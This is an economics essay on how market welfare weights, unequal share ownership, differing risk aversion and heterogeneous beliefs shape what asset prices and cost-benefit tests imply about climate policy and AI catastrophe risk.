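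People's purchases don't reveal how one person's marginal utility of income compares with another's, because multiplying a person's utility function by ten changes none of her choices. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, finds no objective method for comparing wellbeing between people. Researchers can estimate how marginal utility depends on income in several ways, but each rests on strong assumptions, so Hammitt concludes that people must choose the welfare weights by judgement. The usual assumption that everyone has the same utility function makes the ratio of two people's marginal utilities independent of the unit of utility, but this assumption is itself such a judgement.

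### Adding up willingness to pay

Suppose a small policy changes person i's utility by Δuᵢ. Her willingness to pay for it, in dollars, is

bᵢ = Δuᵢ/uᵢ′(cᵢ).

If the policy harms her, bᵢ is negative and its size is the compensation she would need. A planner with market weights multiplies Δuᵢ by 1/uᵢ′(cᵢ), which gives bᵢ again. The change in weighted welfare is therefore

b₁ + b₂ + …,

and the policy passes exactly when this sum is positive. Multiplying utilities by market weights and adding up everyone's willingness to pay without any weights are the same test.

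Market weights can make a project for a few rich people look better than one for many poor people. Suppose a town has the same incomes as the example economy, everyone has log utility, and the budget will pay for one of two flood defences. The first would save each of the 10 rich people 1 percent of their consumption, and the second would do the same for each of the 50 poor people. The rich would pay $1,900 each for the first, or $19,000 in total, and the poor would pay $100 each for the second, or $5,000 in total, so a planner with market weights builds the first. But a 1 percent loss lowers everyone's log utility by the same amount, so the second defence does five times as much good if everyone counts equally.

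Willingness to pay to avoid a disaster works in the same way. In the original example, a poor person with γ = 2 would pay about $10 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half her consumption, and a rich person with γ = 1 would pay about $132 to remove the same risk to his. She is the more worried of the two, because she would pay twice her expected loss and he would pay only 1.4 times his, but his concern counts 13 times as much in the sum.

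The two tests agree only for small changes. If a policy were certain to cost the poor person half of her $10,000, she would pay $5,000 to stop it, but a planner with market weights would count her loss as $10,000, because her marginal utility rises as her consumption falls. A small change in the probability of a large disaster counts as a small change, so the tests also agree on policies that make a catastrophe slightly more or less likely.

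Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, traces this way of adding up dollars to the compensation test that Kaldor and Hicks proposed in 1939 and 1940. A project passes the test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Economists had by then largely stopped comparing different people's utility, after Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody could observe how they compare. Stanton objects that the test still makes this comparison, because adding up money treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Stanton also quotes Amartya Sen's description of compensation tests as "either redundant or unconvincing". They are redundant if the winners pay, because one can then judge the result directly, and unconvincing if the winners don't, because the losers gain nothing from compensation they never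 receive.

### Why climate modellers adopted the weights

Most of the argument over market weights has taken place in climate economics. An integrated assessment model links an economy to a simple climate on a computer. Production causes emissions, warming reduces later production, and the modeller looks for the path of emission cuts that gives the highest welfare over a long period. In *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, Nordhaus and Yang (1996) used a model called RICE, which divides the world into regions, to compare a pure market outcome with countries cooperating and with countries acting separately. They found that cooperation would reduce emissions much more than separate action.

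If a climate model divides the world into regions with equal weights, and marginal utility falls as consumption rises, moving a dollar from a rich region to a poor one increases total utility. The model's best climate policy would then include equalising incomes around the world. In a passage that Stanton quotes, Yang and Nordhaus complained in 2006 that capital from the richest region "inundates" the small channels they had provided for technology transfers. Keller and colleagues admitted in 2003 that large capital flows would greatly improve social welfare, but they used the weights implied by market prices because climate change would otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

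Market weights solve this problem because the planner no longer gains anything by moving a dollar from one region to another. As Stanton describes it, modellers first run the model without weights or transfers between regions. They then set each region's weight in each period to one divided by its marginal utility, and run the model again. In 1999 Manne, who worked on another such model, called the weights each region's "dollar voting rights".

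*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025) gives a second reason for adopting market weights. A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, and firms reduce their emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost more than the charge. If every region has the same price, the world cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in dollars. Market weights make a uniform price optimal because they count a dollar of cost equally in every region.

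Negishi gives each person a single weight, which works when people can borrow and lend freely. In the version of RICE that Lang uses, however, regions cannot trade with one another, so their marginal utilities change at different rates and modellers have to recalculate the weights for every period. A fast-growing region's marginal utility falls quickly, so its weight rises quickly, and the planner values the region's future consumption more highly than its residents do. Lang cites work by Dennig and Emmerling and by Anthoff and colleagues showing that this distorts decisions about saving. Anthoff and colleagues also found that the solution is not Pareto efficient, so some people could gain without anyone losing.

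### Stanton's objection

Stanton argues that the weights freeze the existing distribution of income and make human welfare count for more in rich regions. They also make the models inconsistent. Modellers assume that future generations will be richer, so they count a dollar of future climate damage for less than a dollar spent on cutting emissions today. But they do not apply the same reasoning to rich and poor regions today. Falling marginal utility therefore weakens the case for cutting emissions now, but the weights prevent it from strengthening the claims of poor countries.

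Modellers reply that large transfers between countries are politically unrealistic. Stanton considers this a poor reason to restrict transfers in a model, because rich countries already transfer some income through aid, and the same models often recommend emission cuts that current technology cannot achieve.

Stanton is also concerned that a policymaker who reads a modeller's technical description of equalising "the shadow price of capital" is unlikely to realise that a policy is optimal only if the welfare of rich countries matters more. Lang attributes a similar complaint about transparency to Abbott and Fenichel (2014). Stanton's proposals include publishing results with and without the weights, and openly maximising the sum of incomes. The second would at least treat rich and poor regions in the same way as rich and poor periods.

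### What happened to carbon prices

Lang made such a comparison using a 12-region version of RICE with a γ of 1.5. Africa's market weight in 2025 is about one seventieth of that of the United States. At this γ, that corresponds to consumption per person about 17 times as high in the United States as in Africa.

Lang then gave everyone equal weight but still ruled out transfers between regions. The table shows the optimal carbon prices for 2025, in 2022 dollars per tonne. The columns use two rates for discounting future utility, a higher one associated with Nordhaus and a lower one associated with Nicholas Stern.

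| | 1.5% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Market weights | $25 | $100 |
| Equal weights, same price everywhere | $29 | $121 |
| Equal weights, regional prices: United States | $338 | over $410 |
| China | $32 | $134 |
| India | $10 | $41 |
| Africa | $5 | $23 |

With the higher discount rate, equal weights raise the uniform price by about 15 percent and lower peak warming only from 3.00°C to 2.93°C. Lowering the discount rate has a much larger effect, quadrupling the price under market weights. Equal weights matter more when prices can vary by region. Rich regions then pay much more and the poorest pay less, cumulative industrial emissions fall by about 21 percent, and peak warming is 2.60°C.

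Equal weights change the uniform price by less than a weight ratio of 70 to 1 might suggest, because a higher price also makes poor people pay more to reduce emissions, and equal weights give more weight to both those costs and the damage avoided. Lang proves for two regions that equal weights raise the uniform price only if the poor region would itself choose a higher price than the rich region. In a simple version with log utility, if climate damage took half as large a share of income in the poor region as in the rich one, equal weights would reduce the price by 17 percent.

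In the full model, the increase comes almost entirely from Africa, which has the highest damages relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. Africa would choose a uniform price more than twice as high as the United States would. Peak warming returned to 3.00°C when Lang removed Africa from the equal-weighted sum, and also when Lang kept Africa in the sum but gave it the same temperature damages as the United States.

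Lang compares market weights to "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights to "one person, one vote". Under some simplifying assumptions, the price under market weights is the average of the prices that the regions would choose, weighted by the size of their economies. With log utility, the price under equal weights is approximately the same average weighted by population. Suppose a rich region wants a price of $20 and a poor region wants $50. If the poor region has 3.7 times as many people and the rich region has 3.2 times the income per person, the price is about $36 under market weights and about $44 under equal weights.

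For an AI risk, as for a carbon price, the effect of equal weights depends on what poorer people would gain and lose, so equal weights do not necessarily lead to more caution.

### Why a description is not an endorsement

Nordhaus has defended the calculation without claiming that the weights are fair. In a 2013 passage that Lang quotes, he wrote that if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic". Nordhaus and Sztorc likewise said that their solution did not represent a world planner allocating resources in the best way. This is a reasonable defence of using the weights to find out what competitive markets would do, but telling a government that the resulting policy is best requires a separate argument for weighting people this way.

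One such argument is that governments should leave fairness to taxes and transfers and choose all other policies by adding up dollars. This argument would succeed if transfers had made everyone's marginal utility equal, because market weights and equal weights would then be the same. Paul Samuelson, whom Stanton quotes, attributed a similar view to Alfred Marshall and other early economists, who thought that dollars spent in the market deserved equal ethical weight only after redistribution. Without those transfers, adding up dollars favours whoever has more of them. Lang adds that the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on who is rich, so a government cannot choose the policy first and deal with the distribution later.

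A planner can rule out transfers and still give everyone equal weight, as Lang did. This addresses another objection to equal weights, that a model should not recommend transfers because they are impossible. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article likewise argues that good policy counts effects on each person's utility equally, even if redistribution will never happen. The town in the flood example may be unable to move money between its residents, but it can still choose which defence to build.

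The weights reflect what people have, regardless of how they got it. A person who doubles her consumption doubles her market weight under log utility and quadruples it with γ = 2, whether the money came from inventing a vaccine or from fraud. With utility functions like these, any Pareto efficient division maximises some weighted sum of utilities, even one in which a single person owns almost everything. So the fact that a market maximises such a sum is not evidence that its distribution is fair.

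The theorem also leaves out harm that people impose on others without paying for it. In Negishi's model, each person's utility depends only on their own consumption. But a company that builds a dangerous AI system may put people at risk who never agreed to it, much as a power station warms the climate for people who do not use its electricity. Lang points out that a market with no emission cuts is inefficient, so its outcome does not maximise even the market-weighted sum of utilities. Market weights in RICE imply an emissions price of $25 a tonne, but an unregulated market charges nothing. Similarly, heavy investment in AI does not show that its catastrophe risk would pass even a test that counts dollars instead of people. That test would require adding up what everyone, including people who own no shares, would pay to avoid the danger, and subtracting the total from the expected gains.

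## Who owns the assets, and whether the rich are less risk-averse

The representative agent is less risk-averse than the average person only if some people consume or own much more than others and those people are also less risk-averse. American data clearly show the inequality. The second condition is much harder to establish, and the main studies disagree about whether rich people are less averse to a given percentage risk.

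### Who owns American shares

The US Federal Reserve estimates household wealth each quarter in its Distributional Financial Accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 percent of households held 50.9 percent of all household shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half held 0.6 percent, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American* (2026) reports from the same accounts that the richest 10 percent held 88 percent and the next 40 percent held 11 percent. Its figures leave out pensions and retirement accounts.

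Ownership is very uneven even within the top 1 percent. The richest 0.1 percent, about 137,000 households, held $16.15 trillion in shares and funds, or about $118 million each, according to wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich*. The poorer half of households held about $370 billion of these assets. The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* counts 67.7 million households in that half, so they averaged about $5,500 each.

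Household wealth is less concentrated than share ownership, partly because many families own homes. The top 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of household wealth and the poorer half hold 2.3 percent, according to Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. In 1990 the top 1 percent held 22.5 percent. Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 21.2 percent of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2002 and 11.6 percent in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 50th*.

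Retirement savings are spread more widely. In a defined-contribution plan, a worker has her own account and bears its gains and losses. The top 1 percent hold only about 12 percent of these accounts by value. That total combines 10.6 percent from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* and 1.2 percent from its *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*. When Liverance's publication used a separate Federal Reserve survey to add the shares in retirement accounts, the top 10 percent's portion was about 82 percent instead of 88.

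The Federal Reserve estimates these numbers by surveying families every three years, applying the survey's ownership shares to national totals, and forecasting the quarters after the latest survey (*Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*). In June 2026 it estimated that the poorer half owned 1.1 percent of stocks in the first quarter. Three months later it published 0.6 percent for the second quarter. A revision probably explains most of the change, since poorer families are unlikely to have sold nearly half their stocks in one quarter. Under either estimate, the poorer half has almost no weight in a wealth-weighted average.

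### Who owns the AI companies

The national figures do not separate AI companies from other businesses. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* count shares in both listed and privately held corporations as corporate equities, so the same total includes a founder's stake in an unlisted AI company and shares held through an index fund.

Some stakes are now publicly known. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed its shares in June 2026, which made him the world's first trillionaire, according to The Spokesman-Review. When OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, restructured in October 2025, it disclosed that its non-profit foundation held about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. New investment since then will have changed these proportions.

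Pension funds and foreign governments also own stakes in AI companies. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the investors included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority. A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's money, so its gains may pay for public services for people who have never chosen an investment. The fund's managers decide how much risk to take, so the γ in the averaging formula is theirs or their government's, not the citizens'.

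Rosenthal and Burke (2020), in *Who's Left to Tax?*, estimated that foreigners owned about 40 percent of US corporate stock in 2019, including foreign companies' stakes in their American subsidiaries. Retirement accounts held about 30 percent and Americans' taxable accounts about a quarter. The richest American households therefore own a much smaller share of all US stock than of the stock that American households hold directly. Some of the foreign owners are also very rich people, but US statistics cannot show how many.

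None of these figures traces AI shares to their final owners and ranks those owners by wealth. Household data suggest that rich people own most of the shares that individuals hold. For the rest, an economist would have to decide whose attitude to risk a foundation, pension fund or foreign state represents.

### People who own no shares

About 44 percent of American families owned no shares in 2025, even indirectly through funds or retirement accounts. The other 56 percent had a median holding of $77,400 (ConsumerAffairs, *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*). Only 19 percent owned shares directly (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). In 2022, 34 percent of families in the lower half by income owned any shares, compared with 95 percent in the top tenth (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*).

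Families without shares have almost no influence on share prices. Suppose a woman who owns none becomes twice as afraid of an AI disaster. Her demand for shares stays at zero, so the price does not move. Grossman and Shiller's sum also excludes her, because it covers only people who adjust their holdings of the asset. She can still affect other prices, such as interest rates, if her savings are in a bank that lends them on.

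Staying out does not prove that she is unusually cautious. An investor with constant relative risk aversion would put roughly this fraction of her wealth into shares:

fraction in shares = μ/(γσ²),

where μ is the expected return above that of a safe asset and σ² is the variance of the return. If μ is 5 percent and σ is 18 percent, someone with γ = 5 should hold about 31 percent in shares. The opportunity to do so is worth about μ²/(2γσ²) of her wealth each year, or 0.77 percent. With $500,000 in savings, that is almost $3,900 a year. With $5,000 it is $39, which may not repay the fees and the time it takes to learn how to invest. Two people with the same γ can therefore make opposite decisions about owning shares.

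*Towards an Explanation of Household Portfolio Choice Heterogeneity* (Vissing-Jørgensen, 2002) estimated that a cost of $50 a year would be enough to explain why half of the non-holders stay out of the stock market. But cost cannot be the whole explanation. *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2021) studied Swedish lottery players, whose winnings depended on chance. Among players who owned no shares beforehand, winning $150,000 raised the probability of owning some by only 12 percentage points. At the returns assumed above, a prize of that size would make investing worth more than $1,100 a year. Many of these players must have had another reason to stay out, such as distrust of the market or pessimism about returns.

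Limited participation also changes what an economist infers from the premium on shares. Mankiw and Zeldes (1991), in *The Consumption of Stockholders and Nonstockholders*, found that only about a quarter of American families owned shares. Using a long-running survey of families' spending on food, they also found that stockholders' consumption moved more closely with the stock market than that of other families. Because stockholders bear more of the market's risk, a lower γ is enough to explain the premium they demand. Mankiw and Zeldes needed a γ of about 100 to explain the premium using all families' consumption, and about 35 using that of families with substantial shareholdings.

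A γ of 35 is still implausible, because someone that risk-averse would give up about 8 percent of her consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 percent. But the comparison shows that using everybody's consumption can make the people who set share prices look more cautious than they are.

In another 2002 paper, *Limited Asset Market Participation and the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, Vissing-Jørgensen estimated how readily people postpone consumption when returns rise. This measure, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, was about 0.3 to 0.4 for stockholders and higher for those with larger holdings. Under constant relative risk aversion, the elasticity equals 1/γ, so the estimates would imply a γ of about 2.5 to 3.3. More general utility functions separate the elasticity from risk aversion, because a person can be willing to postpone consumption and still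 dislike gambles. The estimates are therefore only indirect evidence that large shareholders are less risk-averse.

Guvenen (2009), in *A Parsimonious Macroeconomic Model for Asset Pricing*, shows why the distinction matters. In his model everyone has an RRA of 6, but people who own no shares are less willing to let their consumption vary over time. They cannot trade shares, so they use safe bonds to smooth out changes in their wages. Stockholders take the other side of these trades, so they bear much of the wage risk as well as the risk of their shares. They therefore demand a high premium for holding shares, which makes the market look cautious even though a small group of rich people sets share prices.

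### Three ways in which wealth and boldness could go together

Rich people put more money at risk than poor people do. At least three explanations fit this fact.

Rich people may simply have lower absolute risk aversion. As in the $4,000 coin toss, this gives them more weight in the formula, but the market's Γ differs from everyone else's only if relative risk aversion also varies with wealth.

Relative risk aversion may also fall as a person gets richer, a pattern economists call decreasing relative risk aversion. Someone who needs $30,000 a year for rent and food can't safely gamble with much of a $40,000 income, but could gamble with most of a $400,000 income.

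Alternatively, bold people may become rich. Suppose shares return 7 percent a year and safe bonds return 2 percent. After 30 years, someone who keeps everything in shares has 7.6 times their original sum, while someone who keeps half in each has 3.7 times. That difference is far too small to explain why the average household in the top 1 percent has about 24 times the wealth of the average household between the 50th and 99th percentiles. A founder who puts everything into one successful company can become that rich, but many equally bold founders fail and so are not among the rich.

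The sources of the largest fortunes fit this last explanation fairly well. Exame's *Até entre os ricos, a desigualdade cresce* (2026) reports Zidar and Zwick's finding that 37 percent of the richest 0.1 percent get most of their income from their own businesses, 26 percent from capital gains, and only 10 percent from wages. Rising share and fund prices account for about $10 trillion of the $14.5 trillion this group has gained since the end of 2019. Some of these people chose to take a large risk, and others happened to own shares that rose in value.

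The last two explanations give the same market figure today, because the formula uses only each person's current γ and weight. But they have different implications for AI. If wealth makes people bolder, an AI boom would lower its beneficiaries' γ, and a tax that shared out the gains would lower the recipients' γ too. If people's attitudes are fixed, the same tax would raise Γ, as it did in the example economy.

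### What people's investments show

The formula for the fraction in shares implies that if richer people hold a larger fraction and everyone expects the same returns, richer people must have a lower γ. A person whose fraction rises from 31 to 62 percent would have halved their γ.

Future wages complicate the comparison. Suppose a young doctor has $100,000 in savings and can count on future wages worth $900,000, while a retired doctor has $1 million in savings. Both have γ = 5 and total wealth of $1 million, so both want about $310,000 in shares. The retired doctor puts 31 percent of her savings into shares, while the young doctor puts in all of his and still wants more. An economist who looked only at the fraction of savings each holds in shares would wrongly conclude that the doctor with less savings is less risk-averse.

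Calvet and Sodini (2014), in *Twin Picks*, addressed some of these difficulties with records of Swedish twins. Sweden taxed wealth at the time, so its government knew what each person owned. Calvet and Sodini estimated each twin's future earnings from income records. They compared twins within each pair, which removes the effect of attitudes that come from shared genes or a shared childhood. The richer twin tended to hold a larger fraction of financial wealth in risky assets. The working-paper version puts the average elasticity at 0.22, meaning that a 1 percent increase in financial wealth goes with a 0.22 percent increase in the risky fraction. At that elasticity, if one twin held 30 percent in risky assets, a twin with ten times the financial wealth would hold about 50 percent.

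Calvet and Sodini interpret this as decreasing relative risk aversion. That is reasonable, but even identical twins can differ in boldness, and the bolder one may have become richer because of it. The elasticity they estimated also falls as wealth rises, so an increase in wealth affects a rich person's portfolio less than a poorer person's, and we cannot safely apply the average of 0.22 to billionaires.

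Researchers can also follow the same family over time. If its basic attitude to risk stays the same while its wealth changes, differences between bold and cautious people cannot explain a change in the fraction it invests in risky assets. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2008), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, used American survey data and found that changes in wealth had almost no effect on the risky fraction of families' liquid assets. Chiappori and Paiella (2011), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, found a small and statistically insignificant effect in Italy. They point out that comparing families at one date gives the right answer only if wealth and attitudes to risk are unrelated.

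These results suggest that people's attitudes to risk are fixed, rather than that money makes them bolder. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Brunnermeier and Nagel also found that families are slow to adjust their portfolios. Someone may feel bolder after an inheritance and still leave the money in the bank for years. A family's portfolio after two or five years may also be a poor guide to how a lifetime of great wealth affects people.

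Another way to measure γ is to find the value that best explains how households save and invest over many years. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) did this for groups of middle-aged Swedish households, using a model with uncertain wages, housing and retirement accounts. The average RRA was 5.24, with a standard deviation of only 0.47. More educated households and those with riskier wages had somewhat lower values. Households differed much more in patience than in risk aversion.

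This is strong evidence against a large gap in γ across the broad population. But a group's estimate does not show how its members differ, and a few extremely rich households cannot have much effect on estimates for ordinary groups.

### What people say about gambles

Guiso and Paiella (2008), in *Risk Aversion, Wealth, and Background Risk*, used a question from a Bank of Italy survey. It offered a security with an even chance of a net gain of 10 million lire, about €5,000, or the loss of everything invested, and asked how much the person would pay for it at most. Someone who did not mind risk would pay €5,000. If a person would pay at most z, a standard approximation gives

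absolute risk aversion ≈ 2(5 − z)/(25 + z²),

with amounts in thousands of euros. A person who would pay €1,000 has an absolute risk aversion of about 0.31. If she consumes €20,000 a year, her RRA is 20 × 0.31, or about 6.

Absolute risk aversion was about 7 percent lower when consumption was 10 percent higher, whereas constant RRA requires a fall of roughly 10 percent. At that rate, someone with ten times the consumption would have about one fifth of the absolute risk aversion instead of one tenth, and so twice the RRA. By this measure, rich people are more cautious about percentage risks than poor people. Guiso and Paiella also found enormous differences in risk aversion between respondents that wealth, age and other characteristics did little to explain.

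The question is a poor test of rich people's attitudes because €5,000 matters so little to them. Suppose someone who consumes €200,000 offers €4,000 for the security because he has not thought about it carefully. The formula gives him an RRA of about 10, although his offer is only €1,000 below the risk-neutral price. A little carelessness or distrust therefore looks like extreme risk aversion. The result is still a reason not to assume that everything rich people do shows a low γ.

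Few studies cover the very wealthy directly. Carroll (2000), in *Portfolios of the Rich*, found that rich American households held far riskier portfolios than others, with much of their wealth in their own businesses. He considered three possible explanations. Rich people may differ from others in risk tolerance, entrepreneurs may have to finance their companies themselves because outsiders will not, and rich people may value leaving money to their heirs in a way that makes them less risk-averse as they get richer. A founder who can't easily sell her shares, or who keeps them to stay in control, may hold more risk than she would like.

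Bender, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Millionaires Speak*, surveyed 2,484 Americans with at least $1 million to invest. Their beliefs about markets and the economy were surprisingly similar to those of the average household. They named professional advice, time until retirement, personal experience and the risk of rare disasters among the strongest influences on how much they held in shares. So at least some wealthy investors say they take disasters into account, but having a million dollars no longer puts someone among the people who own most of the market. Liverance reports that 21.5 percent of American families have a net worth of $1 million or more, while the richest 0.1 percent have more than $200 million on average.

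### How large the gap could be

One can put these estimates into the averaging formula and see how far the market's figure might lie from one that counts each household equally. The table divides households by wealth into the poorer half, the next 49 percent and the top 1 percent. The next 49 percent always have γ = 5.24, the Swedish average, and the rows make different assumptions about the others:

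- Everyone has the same γ.
- The top 1 percent are two standard deviations below the Swedish average, and everyone else is at the average.
- Relative tolerance rises with wealth at the rate that Calvet and Sodini found for the risky fraction of financial wealth.
- RRA rises with consumption at the rate that Guiso and Paiella found.

The head-count figure is the inverse of households' average tolerance, so the last four columns differ only in their weights. The Federal Reserve's accounts do not cover consumption, so the consumption column assumes that the poorer half consume 25 percent of the total, the next 49 percent consume 65 percent and the top 1 percent consume 10 percent. The other two columns use the shares of net worth and of stocks reported above.

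| Assumption | γ of poorer half / next 49% / top 1% | Head count | Consumption weights | Net-worth weights | Stock weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same γ | 5.2 / 5.2 / 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Swedish spread | 5.2 / 5.2 / 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Twin estimate | 11.0 / 5.2 / 2.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Italian estimate | 3.9 / 5.2 / 9.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

The twin estimate produces the largest gap in the expected direction. The market's γ is 23 percent below the head-count figure with consumption weights and about half that figure with stock weights. Both numbers probably overstate the effect, because the calculation attributes the whole increase in the risky fraction to a difference in γ and applies an average elasticity to people far richer than most of the twins. The gap is at most 10 percent with the Swedish spread, and with the Italian estimate the market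 is more risk-averse than its average member.

The choice of weights is almost as important as the choice of γ. Consumption weights are correct in a complete market, while net-worth and stock weights leave out future wages and so exaggerate the influence of the rich. Income and wealth inequality can also move in opposite directions. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) finds that income inequality fell slightly over those three years, while the top 1 percent's share of wealth kept rising.

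For share prices, a better way to allow for limited participation is to drop the people who own no shares and weight the rest by consumption. If nobody in the poorer half owned shares, the twin estimate would give a market γ of 4.6, about a third below the head-count figure of 7.0. This is only a rough guide, because some of the poorer half own shares and some of the next 49 percent do not.

A much larger gap would require the richest people to have very low risk aversion. Suppose everyone outside the top 1 percent has γ = 5.24 and the top 1 percent account for 10 percent of consumption. To halve the market's γ to 2.62, the top 1 percent would need a γ of about 0.5. Someone with that γ and an income of $40,000 would pay only $100 to avoid the $4,000 coin toss, while someone with the same income and γ = 5.24 would pay about $1,000. A few founders may be this tolerant of risk, but no study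 described here finds that the rich as a group are. So if share prices suggest that investors are almost indifferent to an AI catastrophe, low risk aversion among the rich is unlikely to be the whole reason.

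## How beliefs and market booms change whose view counts

Protection against disaster may be cheap because investors tolerate risk or because they think a disaster is unlikely. In most of the examples so far, everyone agreed about the probabilities. When people disagree, market prices reflect an average of their probabilities as well as their attitudes to risk, and people with more money again count for more. A boom or a crash shifts wealth between people who disagree, so it can change the average even if nobody changes their mind.

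### How prices average probabilities

Take the trading condition of Benninga and Mayshar, give everyone log utility, and let each person have her own probability πᵢₛ for state s. Marginal utility is then 1/c, so person i's consumption in that state is

cᵢₛ = β πᵢₛ cᵢ₀/pₛ.

Someone who thinks a state twice as likely as her neighbour does will buy twice as much consumption in it, relative to what she consumes today. Adding up over everyone and solving for the state price gives

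pₛ = β × (C₀/Cₛ) × (s₁π₁ₛ + s₂π₂ₛ + …),

where C₀ and Cₛ are total consumption today and in state s, and sᵢ is the person's share of consumption today. The price is the same as if everyone believed the average in the last bracket. People with log utility and the same β consume the same fraction of their wealth even when they disagree about the future, so this is also a wealth-weighted average.

In the example economy of 100 people, suppose that everyone has log utility. The ten rich people, who have 47.5 percent of the wealth, think the chance of the 40 percent disaster is 1 percent. The other 90 people think it is 10 percent. The price of a claim that pays out in the disaster then implies a probability of

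0.475 × 1% + 0.525 × 10% = 5.7%.

The average across people is 9.1 percent. These beliefs are invented, but they show that market prices can imply much less concern than the public has, even if the rich dislike risk as much as everyone else.

If attitudes differ too, the beliefs of tolerant people count for more. Suppose everyone starts with the same probability for a mild slump, and one person raises hers by 1 percent. At the old price she wants more consumption in the slump, enough to lower her marginal utility there by 1 percent. This takes 1 percent of her absolute tolerance, tᵢ. Somebody has to sell it to her, so the price rises until purchases and sales balance. For small changes in several people's beliefs,

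proportional rise in pₛ ≈ (t₁/T) × (proportional rise in π₁ₛ) + (t₂/T) × (proportional rise in π₂ₛ) + …

Each person's belief affects the price in proportion to tᵢ/T, their share of total risk tolerance, which is also their share of a small loss. With the example's original attitudes, γ = 1 for the rich and γ = 2 for everyone else, the rich have 64.4 percent of total tolerance. If they all cut their probability of a slump by a tenth, the price of the slump claim falls by about 6.4 percent. If all 50 poor people do the same, it falls by less than 1 percent.

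In *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Jouini and Napp (2007) showed that in standard cases the market's probability is an average of individual probabilities, weighted by risk tolerance. To reproduce every price, a representative agent who holds this average belief also needs an extra discount factor, and in these cases its size is proportional to how widely beliefs are spread.

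### How a few optimists can insure many pessimists

In *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Chen, Joslin and Tran (2010) calculated how much a small group of optimists can change prices. Their model has two groups of investors, both with γ = 4, who can trade any risk. Both groups agree that a disaster would cut total consumption by 40 percent. The pessimists expect one about every 60 years, a chance of 1.7 percent a year, and the optimists expect one every 1,000 years.

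If pessimists own all the wealth, the premium on a claim to total consumption is 4.7 percent a year. It falls to 2.7 percent when optimists own a tenth of the wealth, and to 1.7 percent when they own a fifth. All three premiums are calculated using the pessimists' probabilities.

The optimists lower the premium by selling disaster insurance. With γ = 4, a 40 percent loss raises marginal utility to 7.7 times its normal level. Before any trade, a pessimist would therefore pay about 13 cents a year for a contract that pays $1 in a disaster, although she thinks the chance of a payout is only 1.7 percent. An optimist expects to pay out a tenth of a cent on the same contract, so she is eager to sell it. In this example, the optimists sell insurance worth up to 40 percent of their wealth and risk losing 70 percent of their consumption.

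A little insurance has a large effect because marginal utility rises steeply with the size of the loss. An investor with γ = 4 who cuts her disaster loss from 40 to 35 percent demands a premium 40 percent lower. When optimists own a fifth of wealth, insurance costs 4.2 times the pessimists' probability of a disaster instead of 7.7 times, which implies that a pessimist loses about 30 percent of her consumption in a disaster.

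An economist who assumed a single investor with γ = 4 facing a 40 percent loss would infer from that insurance price an annual disaster probability of about 0.9 percent. But the investors who own four fifths of all wealth believe the probability is 1.7 percent, and the wealth-weighted average belief is almost 1.4 percent. Chen, Joslin and Tran caution in the version published in 2012 that disaster probabilities inferred from asset prices disproportionately reflect the beliefs of a small group of optimists.

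The inferred probability is below even the wealth-weighted average because of the high γ. When everyone has the same γ, the market's probability is

(s₁π₁^(1/γ) + s₂π₂^(1/γ) + …)^γ,

with shares of today's consumption as weights. Under log utility, someone who thinks a disaster ten times as likely as another person does buys ten times as much consumption in it, relative to what she consumes today. With γ = 4 she buys only 1.8 times as much, so her fear raises the price by less. In the economy of 100 people, with the rich at 1 percent and the others at 10 percent, the market's probability falls from 5.7 percent under log utility to 4.6 percent with γ = 2 and 3.9 percent with γ = 4.

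Making the pessimists more frightened does not reliably restore the premium. Chen and colleagues raised the pessimists' estimate of the chance of a disaster from 1.7 to 2.5 percent a year. The premium is then 6.8 percent if pessimists own everything, but it falls to 4.1 percent if optimists hold 2 percent of wealth and to less than 1 percent if they hold more than 8.5 percent. More frightened pessimists buy more insurance, so they would lose less in a disaster.

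The premium can be low even when every investor fears a disaster. In another example, one group expects rare disasters that cut consumption by 40 percent, and the other expects more frequent ones that cut it by 30 percent. If either group owned all the wealth, the premium would be 4.6 percent. When both own some, they insure each other against the disaster that each fears most, and the premium is below 2 percent whenever the second group owns between 9 and 99 percent of wealth. Investors who fear an AI-assisted cyberattack and investors who fear mass unemployment could in principle make the same kind of trade.

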